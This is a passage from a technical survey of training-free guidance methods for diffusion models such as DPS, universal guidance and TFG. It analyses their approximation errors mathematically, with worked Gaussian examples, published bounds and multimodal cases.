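These papers date from 2021 to 2024, and image generators have changed a great deal since, but the methods are still used. DPS remains a standard baseline for inverse problems. *A Stabilized Path-Space Approach* implements it alongside ΠGDM and DAPS (decoupled annealing posterior sampling) on tasks that include inpainting and phase retrieval. DAPS breaks the problem into a series of easier ones, each with a Gaussian in place of the base distribution. According to *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling*, DAPS is appealing because DPS changes the sample only a little at each step and so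 has trouble making large corrections late in sampling. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tests three popular algorithms, including DPS. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies DPS to electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from electrical measurements at its surface.

For rewards other than measurements, recent work draws more on universal guidance and TFG. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses all three parts of universal guidance to design crystals, on the view that the forward step alone is too weak. *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (Belardi, Lovelace and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from DPS to the more elaborate universal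 guidance and TFG, and identifies the noise that approximate guidance terms add to sampling as a problem. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) uses universal guidance, FreeDoM, MPGD and loss-guided diffusion as baselines.

Newer diffusion models may also change how well older guidance rules work. Most denoisers predict the noise ε, and the sampler recovers the clean image as x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε)/a_t. Dividing by a_t magnifies any error in ε, about tenfold when a_t = 0.1. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, tested models that predict the clean image directly and found that guided samples stayed realistic more reliably in a benchmark of bird species and in style transfer. Predicting the clean image directly reduces the error in x̂_0 that comes from imperfect learning, but the bias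 from scoring x̂_0 remains even when the denoised mean is perfect.

### Comparison of the substitutes

The table lists each method's approximation to V_t/β, the quantity whose gradient exact guidance adds to the score. The last column assumes a perfect denoiser and the multiplier implied by the reward-tilted target, with no extra guidance strength.

| Method | Substitute for V_t/β | Networks differentiated at each step | When the guidance term is exact |
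|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | Log probability of y from a classifier trained on noisy images | Classifier | Ideal classifier |
| Reconstruction guidance | −a_t²‖x^a − x̂^a‖²/(2σ_t²) | Denoiser | As noise vanishes |
| DPS | r(x̂_0)/β | Denoiser and reward | As noise vanishes, or for a Gaussian base distribution with a linear reward |
| Universal guidance | Forward step: r(x̂_0)/β. Backward step: none, since it shifts x̂_0 directly towards higher reward | Forward step: denoiser and reward. Backward step: reward only | Forward step: as for DPS. Backward step: not in general |
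| FreeDoM | r(x̂_0)/β | Denoiser and reward | As for DPS |
| Loss-guided diffusion | Log of the average of exp(r/β) over Gaussian samples around x̂_0 | Denoiser and reward | As noise vanishes, or for a Gaussian denoising posterior with the assumed variance and unlimited samples |
| TFG | log f̃(x̂_0), plus a direct shift of x̂_0 | Denoiser and reward | Only with settings that reduce it to DPS or loss-guided diffusion, under the conditions for those methods |

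## Mathematical analysis of the error in a single guidance step

DPS in effect replaces the soft value V_t with the expected reward, and then the expected reward with the reward of the denoised mean. A second-order expansion at a fixed noisy state x_t shows the error each replacement introduces. Here m is the denoised mean x̂_0, and Σ is the posterior covariance, written C_t above.

### The two missing terms

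Take the soft value first. Expanding the exponential inside V_t = β log E[exp(r/β) | x_t], and then the logarithm, gives

V_t = E[r | x_t] + Var[r | x_t]/(2β) + terms of order 1/β².

Kim gives the same expansion. Next, expand the reward around m:

r(x_0) ≈ r(m) + ∇r(m)ᵀ(x_0 − m) + ½(x_0 − m)ᵀ∇²r(m)(x_0 − m).

The linear part averages to zero, because m is the mean. The quadratic part averages to ½tr(Σ∇²r(m)), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. To the same order, the variance of the reward comes from the linear part alone and equals ∇r(m)ᵀΣ∇r(m). Together,

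V_t ≈ r(m) + ½tr(Σ∇²r(m)) + (1/2β)∇r(m)ᵀΣ∇r(m).

We call the middle term the curvature term and the last one the variance term. Replacing the soft value with the expected reward drops the variance term, and replacing the expected reward with the reward of the denoised mean drops the curvature term.

The variance term is never negative. It raises the value of noisy states whose outcome is still uncertain, since exponential weighting favours the best outcomes. The curvature term can have either sign, and is negative when the reward peaks near m. Only the variance term contains β, so a stronger tilt makes it larger relative to the curvature term.

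The expansion holds when the posterior is narrow compared with the distance over which the reward's slope changes, and when the reward varies across the posterior by much less than β. For the earlier noisy state with a 1% chance of reward 1, the expected reward plus Var[r]/(2β) gives 0.0105 at β = 10, which matches the true soft value. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.06, but the true value is 0.54.

Guidance follows gradients, so omitting a large term causes no error if the term is the same for every x_t. Suppose the base distribution is a one-dimensional Gaussian and we measure y = x_0 + noise, where the noise has variance s². With r(x_0) = −(y − x_0)²/2 and β = s², the curvature term is −v/2, where v is the variance of x_0 given x_t. Here v depends on the diffusion noise level but not on x_t, so the curvature term has no gradient. DPS therefore computes the exact gradient of the expected reward,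 and all of its error comes from the variance term.

That error can still be very large. The exact log likelihood has slope (y − m)/(s² + v) with respect to m, whereas DPS uses (y − m)/s². With s = 0.1 and v = 1, the DPS slope is 101 times too large. Adding the variance term to DPS would not fix this, because the slope would become (1 − v/s²)(y − m)/s², which points away from the measurement at these values. The expansion identifies the missing terms but gives a usable correction only when the tilt is weak.

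### The gradient error as a covariance

Kim gives an exact formula for the gradient of the expected reward, with no expansion. By Bayes' rule and Tweedie's formula, the log density of the denoising posterior has the gradient

∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = (a_t/σ_t²)(x_0 − m)

with respect to x_t. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over the posterior gives

∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = (a_t/σ_t²) Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t].

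The expected reward therefore rises fastest in the direction of the covariance between clean samples and their rewards. The formula does not use the derivative of the reward. In the cat and dog example, the covariance at the state halfway between the two animals is ½ even if the reward jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between them and is flat everywhere else.

DPS guidance has the same form. Let r̄(x_0) = r(m) + ∇r(m)ᵀ(x_0 − m) be the straight-line approximation to the reward at the denoised mean. The product Σ∇r(m), which DPS computes by its backward pass through the denoiser, equals the covariance of x_0 with r̄(x_0). Subtracting gives

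∇r(m) − ∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = −(a_t/σ_t²) Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − r̄(x_0) | x_t],

where both gradients on the left are with respect to x_t. DPS keeps the part of the reward that is linear around m and loses everything else, which for the jumping reward is the whole signal.

The effect of noise on the error is easier to see in the shift of the denoised mean than in the gradient. The gradient contains the factor a_t/σ_t², which shrinks both the true gradient and the error to zero at the highest noise levels, but this factor cancels in the shift. Guidance by the expected reward shifts the mean by Cov[x_0, r | x_t]/β, and the DPS error in this shift is Cov[x_0, r − r̄ | x_t]/β. At low noise, the posterior is so narrow that a smooth reward is almost linear across it, and the error disappears. At high noise, the posterior approaches the entire base distribution, over which few useful rewards are close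 to linear. The trace of Σ, averaged over noisy states, is the smallest mean squared error that any denoiser could achieve. It rises with the noise level from zero to the total variance of the base distribution, although individual noisy states can depart from this trend.

Kim also tested single steps in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using HPSv2, a network trained to predict human preferences, as the reward. Kim took 16 noisy states from each of four noise ranges and moved each state a small distance along the DPS direction and the same distance against it. Kim then finished the generation eight times with shared noise and compared the rewards. The gain at high noise was less than half the gain at low noise. This fits the covariance formula but is weak evidence for it, because nobody knows the true gradient in such a model, and even a perfect step might gain less at high noise.

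The formulas also assume that the denoiser returns the exact posterior mean. If it does, its Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) is a multiple of Σ and therefore symmetric. Kim ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 with classifier-free guidance, as users normally do, and found that the Jacobian of its velocity was strongly asymmetric. The predicted clean image is therefore not the mean of any denoising posterior, and the formulas apply only loosely.

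The same calculation works for the soft value. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Solving General Noisy Inverse Problem via Posterior Sampling*, carry it out with the likelihood of a measurement in place of the reward:

∇p(y | x_t) = E[p(y | x_0) ∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) | x_t].

Dividing by p(y | x_t) gives the exact guidance term. For a general reward, the result is

∇V_t/β = (a_t/σ_t²)(m* − m),

where m* is the mean of the denoising posterior after reweighting by exp(r/β). Exact guidance thus moves the denoised mean to m*, a weighted average of clean samples that the model could still produce from x_t.

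Tang and colleagues estimate the average with samples from a Gaussian around m, much as loss-guided diffusion does, and argue that this is more accurate than DPS, particularly early in generation. They set the spread of the Gaussian from the misfit between y and A(m). This misfit contains no direct information about parts of the image that the measurement leaves out, such as the missing region in inpainting.

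### Linear rewards

For a linear reward, r(x) = wᵀx, the linear approximation has no error, so DPS has the exact gradient of the expected reward. Kim therefore calls DPS exact for linear rewards. This is correct for Kim's definition of the value as E[r | x_t]. However, the same paper gives the reward-tilted distribution as the target of guidance, and sampling from that distribution requires the gradient of the soft value.

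In the cat and dog example, where the reward rises linearly from cat to dog, DPS shifts the denoised mean at the halfway state by 1/(2β), while exact guidance shifts it by tanh(1/(2β)). At β = 10, both shifts are 0.05. At β = 1, the DPS shift is 0.50 and the exact shift is 0.46. At β = 0.1, the exact shift is just under 1, which takes the mean almost to the dog, but the DPS shift is 5, which takes it far beyond any image the model can produce. Exact guidance cannot overshoot like this because m* is always an average of possible samples.

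DPS is exact for every linear reward if and only if the posterior is Gaussian. Exactness requires the reweighted mean m* to equal m + Σw/β for all w, and only a Gaussian has this property. A Gaussian posterior requires a Gaussian base distribution, since dividing the posterior by the Gaussian noising density recovers p(x_0) up to a constant. No realistic image model meets this condition. An exact rule for linear rewards exists, but it evaluates the denoiser at a shifted noisy state instead of differentiating it.

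### Values learned from different data

A network that predicts the reward directly from x_t never scores the blurry mean, but it has other errors. StitchVM, the method in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026), joins the early layers of a denoiser to the later layers of a reward network and trains the result to predict a clean image's reward from its noised version. The paper defines the soft value but trains on the plain reward because training was more stable. With a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is then the expected reward, which includes the curvature term but lacks the variance term.

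Its average is also over the wrong images unless the training data match the output of the generator. Let q be the distribution of the training data. The covariance formula holds for any distribution of clean samples, so Kim applies it under q and under p and subtracts:

(gradient of the learned value) − ∇E[r | x_t] = (a_t/σ_t²)(Cov_q − Cov_p)[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t].

At low noise, the noisy state almost determines the clean image, and the two covariances agree wherever q has examples. At high noise, the learned gradient reflects what raises the reward among the training images in general. StitchVM trains on photographs and other images with an empty prompt, but its generator works from a specific prompt. If landscapes scored well in the training set, the network could make a picture of a car look more like a landscape, even if that would not improve pictures of cars.

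Kim bounds this mismatch too. Averaged over noisy states, the KL divergence between the two denoising posteriors is

Δ_t = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_t ‖ q_t),

where q_t is q after noising to level t. It rises from zero at the clean end to KL(p ‖ q) at full noise. If the reward always lies between −B and B, the average error in the value is at most B√(2Δ_t). The bound covers the value but not its gradient. Because the factor a_t/σ_t² grows as the noise falls, the gradient error need not shrink steadily along with the bound. Training on the generator's own samples removes the mismatch, but the network must then average over rewards that vary widely for the same x_t, especially at high noise.

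A noisy classifier has the same problem with its training data. With ideal training, its guidance term is

(a_t/σ_t²)(E_q[x_0 | x_t, y] − E_q[x_0 | x_t]).

Exact guidance has p in place of q in both averages, so the classifier loses neither the variance term nor the curvature term.

Another possible remedy for the blurry mean is to run a deterministic sampler from x_t to a finished image and differentiate the reward through the whole trajectory. Kim analyses a network that learns this gradient and finds that, for a linear reward and a standard Gaussian base distribution, the gradient is too large by a factor of √(a_t² + σ_t²)/a_t, even though DPS is exact in this case. On the flow matching schedule, where a_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, the factor is 1.4 halfway through and about 9 at t = 0.9. Scoring a realistic image instead of the mean does not help if that image is only one point of the posterior.

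### Published bounds on the Jensen gap

Several papers bound the error of DPS without calculating it. The simplest bound concerns the curvature term. If the gradient of the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, then E[r | x_t] and r(m) differ by at most (K/2)tr(Σ). *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) proves this with a Taylor expansion around m. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives the same bound for guidance by a critic, a network that estimates how well an action will turn out.

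The original DPS paper, *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022), bounds a different quantity, the difference J between the average likelihood E[p(y | x_0) | x_t] and the likelihood at the denoised mean:

J ≤ (d/√(2πs²)) exp(−1/(2s²)) · max‖∇A‖ · E[‖x_0 − m‖ | x_t],

where d is the dimension and s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The last factor goes to zero at the clean end, as it should. The paper also points out that the bound vanishes as s grows, and offers this as a possible reason why DPS works well with noisy measurements.

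The constant in this bound is wrong except at s = 1. The proof requires the maximum slope of a Gaussian density, which in one dimension is exp(−½)/(√(2π)s²), but the paper uses exp(−1/(2s²))/√(2πs²). The difference is large when measurements are precise. In the earlier example with s = 0.1 and v = 1, if y − m = 1, the average likelihood is 0.24 and the likelihood at the mean is below 10⁻²¹, so J is 0.24. The published bound is about 6 × 10⁻²². The correct slope gives a bound of 19, which holds but is uninformative because this likelihood never exceeds 4. Even a tight bound on J would not bound the error in the guidance term, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood, because two tiny likelihoods are close together even when their logarithms have very different slopes.

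Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, prove a lower bound for the loss L, which is minus the reward. If L curves upwards by at least k in every direction and the posterior is Gaussian, then

E[L(x_0) | x_t] − L(m) ≥ (k/2)tr(Σ).

Their proof pairs each point m + δ with its mirror image m − δ. The average loss of the pair exceeds the loss at m by at least (k/2)‖δ‖², and averaging over δ gives the result. The trace is a sum over all dimensions, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap is very large for images and drives samples away from realistic noisy states. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites this lower bound as a challenge to the upper bound in the DPS paper and to the view that DPS approximates the conditional score.

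The two bounds do not conflict, because one is about likelihoods and the other is about losses. Yang and colleagues object that the DPS bound needs a loss with bounded derivatives, which a squared error lacks, but the DPS proof instead differentiates the likelihood and the measurement operator. The likelihood has bounded derivatives, and so does any linear measurement operator. A better objection to the DPS bound is that its constant is wrong.

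The lower bound on the Jensen gap also does not show that guidance goes wrong. Its assumption fails in many linear inverse problems, because the squared error has no curvature in directions that the measurement ignores. For L = ‖y − Ax_0‖², the gap is exactly tr(AΣAᵀ), whatever the shape of the posterior. The gap grows with the number of measured pixels, but so does the loss, which is a sum over the same pixels. More importantly, if the base distribution is Gaussian, which is where the lower bound is easiest to justify, the gap is the same for every x_t. It therefore causes no error in the gradient of the expected reward, however large it is. DPS still has the wrong guidance term in this setting, but the error comes from the variance term, which the lower bound does not cover.

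### From one step to a finished sample

For stochastic samplers, a standard result called Girsanov's theorem links the errors of single steps to the final distribution. Let π̂ be the distribution of samples from a sampler that uses G_t in place of the exact term, with infinitely small steps and the correct starting noise. Then

KL(π ‖ π̂) ≤ ½ ∫ g_t² E‖G_t − ∇V_t/β‖² dt,

where g_t² is the variance of the fresh noise added per unit of time, and the average is over the states that an exactly guided sampler visits. Small errors at every step therefore guarantee a small bias. Large errors guarantee nothing, because they can cancel between noise levels, or affect details that later steps will settle anyway.

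The effect of an error depends on when it occurs as well as on its size. When the reward changes abruptly between cats and dogs, the error of DPS vanishes in the last steps, but by then each sample is already a cat or a dog. Without earlier guidance toward dogs, about half the samples are dogs, whereas the target at β = 0.1 consists almost entirely of dogs.

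## Cases where the bias of the final samples can be calculated

With a Gaussian base distribution and a quadratic reward, we can follow a sampler from pure noise to the final sample and compare its output exactly with the reward-tilted distribution.

### A Gaussian example worked in full

Take the standard Gaussian p = N(0, 1) as the base distribution and r(x) = −(x − a)²/2 as the reward, which peaks at a. This is also the inverse problem of recovering x from one measurement that reads a and has noise variance β. The reward-tilted distribution is again Gaussian. Its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, is 1 from the base distribution plus 1/β from the reward. It therefore has

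mean a/(1 + β) and variance β/(1 + β).

We add noise with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which continuously shrinks the sample and adds noise, with a_t = e^(−t) and σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t). We write u for a_t, the fraction of the clean signal that remains. During generation, u rises from almost 0 to 1. Noisy states are standard Gaussian at every noise level, so the score is −x_t, the denoised mean is m = u x_t, and the posterior variance is v = 1 − u².

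DPS scores the denoised mean and differentiates, which gives

G_t = u(a − m)/β.

For the exact term, we average exp(r(x_0)/β) over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The result is proportional to exp(−(a − m)²/(2(β + v))), and the gradient of its logarithm is

∇V_t/β = u(a − m)/(β + v) = G_t / (1 + v/β).

The two terms always point in the same direction, but the DPS term is too large by a factor of 1 + v/β. At β = 1/4, this factor falls from about 5 at the start of generation, when v is about 1, to 1 at the end. Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the same factor and divide by it in a correction they call reward damping.

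The effect of the excess on the final samples follows from how the sampler updates the state. Over a short time dt, a stochastic sampler changes the state by (x + 2 × score + 2G_t)dt plus fresh noise of variance 2dt, and a deterministic sampler changes it by (x + score + G_t)dt. Since the score is −x, the stochastic change simplifies to (−x + 2G_t)dt plus the noise, and the deterministic change simplifies to G_t dt. The calculation is easier if progress is measured in u, which grows by du = u dt.

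For the stochastic sampler, the mean M of the states satisfies

dM/du = −M/u + (2/β)(a − uM).

With the terms in M collected on the left, multiplying both sides by u exp(u²/β) makes the left side the derivative of u exp(u²/β)M and the right side (2a/β)u exp(u²/β). Integrating from u = 0 to u = 1 gives the final mean, a(1 − e^(−1/β)).

The variance S satisfies dS/du = −(2/u + 4u/β)S + 2/u, where the last term comes from the fresh noise. Solving this equation with the integrating factor u² exp(2u²/β) gives a final variance of (β/2)(1 − e^(−2/β)).

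The deterministic sampler follows dx/du = (a − ux)/β. The distance between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/(2β)) over the whole run, so the variance falls from 1 to e^(−1/β). The final mean is

(a/β) ∫ exp(−(1 − u²)/(2β)) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Replacing β with β + 1 − u² in these equations gives either sampler the exact term, and its samples then have the target's mean and variance. The differences in the table therefore come entirely from the DPS approximation.

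| β | Quantity | Target | Stochastic DPS | Deterministic DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mean | 0.091a | 0.095a | 0.097a |
| 10 | Variance | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.905 |
| 1 | Mean | 0.5a | 0.632a | 0.725a |
| 1 | Variance | 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.368 |
| 1/4 | Mean | 0.8a | 0.982a | 1.280a |
| 1/4 | Variance | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.018 |

The bias hardly matters at β = 10, but at β = 1/4 the deterministic sampler covers almost none of the target. With a = 3, for instance, 95% of the target lies between 1.5 and 3.3, while 95% of the deterministic samples lie between 3.6 and 4.1, beyond even the point where the reward is highest.

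As β shrinks further, the target's variance becomes close to β. Stochastic DPS produces about half that variance, whereas the variance of deterministic DPS falls exponentially.

The same kind of comparison is possible for Gaussian data in many dimensions. *Exact Evaluation of the Accuracy of Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Pierret and Galerne, 2025) does this for deblurring. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this test, DPS produced biased samples and instabilities. Its error was still smaller than that of ΠGDM, which, unlike DPS, accounts for the posterior covariance, though only crudely. A third method, CGDM, was more accurate than both but slower.

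### Why fresh noise softens the bias

In this example, x and the score cancel, so an unguided deterministic sampler leaves every state where it is, and a state at x_t = 2 finishes at 2. But DPS evaluates the reward at the denoised mean, u x_t, which is only 1 when u = 0.5. If the reward peaks at 1.5, DPS pushes the state further up even though it would already finish above the peak. Later steps move it back down, but not far enough. For a stochastic sampler, the denoised mean is the correct average outcome because fresh noise will replace part of the current state, and the mean of the final samples never passes the peak a.

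A displacement at signal level u reaches the final sample multiplied by exp(−(1 − u²)/(2β)) in the deterministic sampler and by u exp(−(1 − u²)/β) in the stochastic one. At β = 1 and u = 0.2, which is early in sampling, these factors are 62% and 8%. Guidance is twice as strong at each step of the stochastic sampler, but much less of its effect at high noise, where the DPS term is least accurate, remains in the final sample.

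Deterministic samples lose variance for a related reason. All their variety comes from the starting noise, which the excessive pull compresses at every step. In a stochastic sampler, only the late pulls act on noise added late, and these are nearly correct. At β = 1/4, half of the final variance comes from noise added after v has fallen below 0.087, where the DPS pull is less than 35% too strong.

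Researchers described this effect for ordinary sampling errors before anyone calculated it for guidance. *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (2023) shows that added noise contracts the error left over from earlier steps, and *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025) notes that a deterministic sampler carries such errors directly into later steps. The effect is more limited with guidance, because fresh noise reduces only past errors and each new step applies the incorrect guidance term again.

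The choice of noise can also bias the samples. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the initial value function bias for a process whose finished sample keeps a squared correlation ψ with the starting noise. The final samples have too low a mean and too high a variance, even when the average over that process's outcomes is exact. With ψ = 0.5 and β = 1, the worked example ends with mean 0.333a and variance 0.556, while the correct values are 0.5a and 0.5. This bias is opposite to that of DPS, so the two can partly cancel. Their formulas imply that deterministic guidance from single samples has the correct variance when ψ is about 0.31, but its mean is then 0.37a. They conclude that no practical schedule of this kind gets both the mean and the variance right.

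### Scoring the end of the deterministic trajectory

If the problem with deterministic DPS is that it scores the wrong endpoint, an obvious remedy is to score the right one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *How to Guide Your Flow* with a flow map, a network that jumps directly from a noisy state to the end of its deterministic trajectory. They derive the method from the control problem of maximising the final reward minus a penalty on the total effort of pushing the sample. Their rule is greedy and chooses each push as if no others would follow. They show that DPS is the same rule with the flow map replaced by a single large step, and they suggest that this is a more natural way to understand DPS than as an approximation to the reward tilt.

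They solve the Gaussian case for three schemes. Let c be the variance of the base distribution, take −(x − a)² as the reward, and let λ be the weight on reward. The final variances are

- c/(1 + 2λc) for the reward-tilted distribution,
- c exp(−2πλ√c) for greedy guidance,
- c/(1 + πλ√c)² for the optimal solution of the control problem.

Greedy guidance no longer overshoots, but its variance still falls exponentially. With c = 1 and λ = 1/2, which corresponds to β = 1 in the worked example, its final samples have mean 0.79a and variance 0.043, a much narrower distribution than deterministic DPS gives at the same setting. When λ is small and c exceeds π², the reward tilt changes the samples faster than greedy guidance does. Greedy guidance therefore does not always reach the highest expected reward of the three for a given λ, although Huang and colleagues describe it that way.

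Changing λ would not recover the tilt either. Both control schemes multiply every sample's distance from a by the same factor f. Starting from N(0, 1), this gives mean (1 − f)a and variance f², whereas a reward-tilted distribution with the same mean has variance f. If we adjust λ until the mean is 0.5a, for example, the variance is 0.25 when it should be 0.5. The optimal control has this error as well as the greedy one, so the error comes from the control problem itself, which fixes the starting noise and optimises each trajectory separately.

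This view describes DPS well when the sampler is deterministic, but less well when it is stochastic, because the denoised mean is then the average outcome.

### Using one sample or many

Guidance can be wrong even when a method scores guesses drawn from the denoising posterior instead of scoring the posterior mean. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a favourable case, in which the k guesses are true posterior samples rather than draws from a rough Gaussian approximation. As in loss-guided diffusion, the method differentiates the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the guesses, here in a deterministic sampler. They first prove that the randomness of the draws averages out as the steps become small, leaving only the average guidance term. This term is still wrong for any finite k.

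With k = 1 the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the average term is the gradient of the expected reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t]/β. For a quadratic reward and a Gaussian posterior, this equals the DPS term, because the curvature term is the same for every x_t. Their theorem for one sample therefore describes the deterministic column of the table, extended to any Gaussian. Each principal direction of the base distribution behaves independently. In a direction with variance c, using the same reward as in the worked example,

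- the final variance is c e^(−c/β), against a target of c/(1 + c/β),
- the mean overshoots a when β is below about 0.585c.

The directions in which the model's samples vary most therefore lose the most variety relative to the target. In one of the paper's test settings, c is 0.5, β is 1/6, and the reward peaks 2.5 units from the centre of the base distribution. The target is centred at 1.88 with variance 0.125, whereas one-sample guidance is centred at 3.07 with variance 0.025, according to the formulas. Running the sampler produced the predicted concentration.

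Using more guesses to compute the guidance term helps little. For this Gaussian case, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from 1 guess to k moves the finished samples by at most a constant times √(log k), where the constant does not depend on the dimension. This is because the guidance term depends on the guesses through their reward-weighted average, which cannot go beyond the most extreme guess, and the largest of k Gaussian draws lies on average at most √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean.

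This gives a rough count of the samples needed in the worked example. The exact term equals the DPS term scored at the reweighted posterior mean, m*, which lies |a − m|√v/(β + v) posterior standard deviations from m. For the weighted average to reach m*, k must be at least

exp((a − m)² v / (2(β + v)²)).

At β = 1/4 and v = 1/2, the formula gives 55 samples when the denoised mean is 3 units from a, and about 9 million when it is 6 units away. At a distance of 1 unit it gives fewer than 2, so the number of samples is not an obstacle there.

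The theorem is therefore strong evidence that increasing k will not remove the bias when the reward favors regions far from where the model's samples normally lie. The evidence is weaker for moderate tilts, which require only small movements that the upper bound may still allow. But the bound limits the movement of every sample, so for any tilt and any finite k, the far tails shrink as fast as they do for k = 1. The target has wider tails, so no finite number of samples reproduces it exactly.

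### Choosing between modes

Dandapanthula and Boffi extend their analysis from a single Gaussian to mixtures of Gaussians, to show how guidance divides samples among separate modes. The exact guidance term is then a weighted sum over the modes. Each mode's weight is the product of three factors: its share of the base distribution, the likelihood of the noisy state x_t under that mode, and the average of exp(r/β) over the mode. The last factor can be so large that a distant mode with high reward dominates the guidance, even when x_t is very unlikely to have come from it. One-sample guidance lacks this factor and averages ordinary reward gradients over posterior samples, which mostly come from the current mode once the noise is low. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that one-sample guidance cannot select high-reward modes that are far from x_t.

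In the cat and dog example, suppose the reward rises smoothly from 0 for cats to 1 for dogs, β is 0.1, and a noisy state has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a dog. The exact term is then about 1,800 times as strong as the gradient of the expected reward. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the gradient of the expected reward is five times too strong, as we saw earlier. One-sample guidance can therefore influence the choice of mode early on, while the posterior still covers both, but it can almost never reverse that choice later.

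One theorem covers an equal mixture of N(μ, σ²) and N(−μ, σ²), with a reward of 0 for nonnegative x and −R for negative x. The target share of nonnegative samples is 1/(1 + e^(−R/β)), but guidance with any finite number of samples leaves the share at one half.

The proof uses the fact that a step reward has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, where a random posterior sample lands with probability zero. The guidance term is therefore zero, and the guided sampler is the same as the unguided one, which treats the two sides symmetrically. This argument does not depend on the distance between the modes and would hold even if they overlapped heavily. The theorem is therefore about rewards without usable gradients, and it does not prove that guidance with a smooth reward ignores distant modes.

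The paper's test supports this narrower reading. With modes at 5 and −5, standard deviation 1, and R/β = 5, the step reward produced the correct mode 50.2% of the time. But when the step was replaced with a smooth bump centred at 3, one-sample guidance shifted trajectories toward the positive mode.

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to choose modes without gradients. It generates n complete samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the step example, it fails only if all n samples fall on the wrong side, so the probability of choosing the correct mode is 1 − 2^(−n). The test results were close to this, at 74.0% for n = 2 and 99.6% for n = 8.

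Best-of-n does not target the reward-tilted distribution either. For a given n, its success rate does not depend on β, and it approaches 100% as n grows. Matching the target in this example requires n = log₂(1 + e^(R/β)), which is about 7 for R/β = 5. At R/β = 0.5, the target success rate is 62%, but n = 2 already gives 75%.

The right n also depends on how common the good mode is. If the good mode made up 1% of the base distribution instead of half, its share of the target at R/β = 5 would be 60%, and best-of-n would need about 91 samples to reach that share. With several modes of different sizes and rewards, generally no single n gives them all the correct shares. When the reward varies within a mode, best-of-n also favours the highest-reward samples in that mode, which adds to any effect guidance has already had.

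### The ratio of DPS density to target density

The calculations so far give the mean and variance of a Gaussian, or the share of samples on one side. Porteous and colleagues give a formula for the whole distribution of stochastic DPS samples. It holds for general base distributions and smooth rewards, and relies on the Feynman–Kac formula, a classical result that links an average over random paths to an equation for how a density spreads.

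The DPS approximation defines a density at each noise level, proportional to p_t(x_t)exp(r(x̂_0(x_t))/β), and these densities lead from plain noise to the target. To carry samples from each density to the next, a sampler would have to take the usual DPS steps and also reweight the samples as it went, multiplying some and discarding others. DPS takes the steps but leaves out the reweighting. The formula adds up what it left out:

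(DPS density at x) / (target density at x) = E[exp(∫ c_t(x_t) dt) | x_0 = x],

apart from a factor for the starting noise that is close to 1 when T is large. The average is over ordinary noising paths that start from the finished sample x. The rate of omitted reweighting is

c_t = −tr(J_t H J_t)/β − ‖G_t‖² − (d/dt) log Z_t.

Here J_t = (a_t/σ_t²)C_t is the derivative of the denoised mean, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at the denoised mean, G_t is the DPS guidance term, and Z_t is the constant that normalises the density at level t.

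The formula can be evaluated for one image by noising it many times, summing c_t along each path, and averaging the exponentials. A ratio above 1 means that DPS produces the image too often. The last term in c_t is the same for all images. For a linear measurement with Gaussian noise, the first term is positive and varies only through J_t. The second term is negative, and it is large in magnitude where DPS guidance would be strong. DPS therefore tends to produce too few images that fit the measurement poorly, because their noised versions would receive strong guidance. If the exact tilt h_t replaces the DPS approximation, c_t is zero everywhere and the ratio is 1.

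Porteous and colleagues test the formula on the two-mode problem mentioned earlier. The modes are centred at heights 5.5 and −5.5 in the plane, and the measured height is 0, with a noise variance of 2.5. The upper mode has a height variance of 1.5, compared with 0.3 for the lower mode, so it extends closer to the measured value. They gave the upper mode only 19.1% of the base distribution so that the two modes would have equal weight in the target.

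The upper mode contained 50.1% of 100,000 samples from the target and 99.07% of 100,000 DPS samples. The formula, solved numerically on a fine grid, predicted 99.05% for DPS. The predicted DPS density added up to 1.087 instead of 1, an error far too small to affect the conclusion. The experiment used the exact score, so no learning error contributed. The measurement should have multiplied the odds of the upper mode relative to the lower one by about 4, but DPS multiplied them by about 450.

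With the quadratic reward, guidance has far too much effect on the choice between modes, whereas in the step-reward theorem it had none. The quadratic reward has a gradient everywhere, and the gradient grows with distance from the measured value, so it acts strongly while a noisy state could still go to either mode. Guidance can therefore affect the choice too little or too much, depending on the reward.

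For linear measurements, Porteous and colleagues also offer a simplified reading of their formula. They replace the noisy states along each path by the finished sample x itself, on the grounds that most of the effect comes from low noise. With α = 1/β for the precision of a single measurement, DPS then samples approximately as if the precision were

α + 2α²K, where K = ∫ J_t² dt in one dimension.

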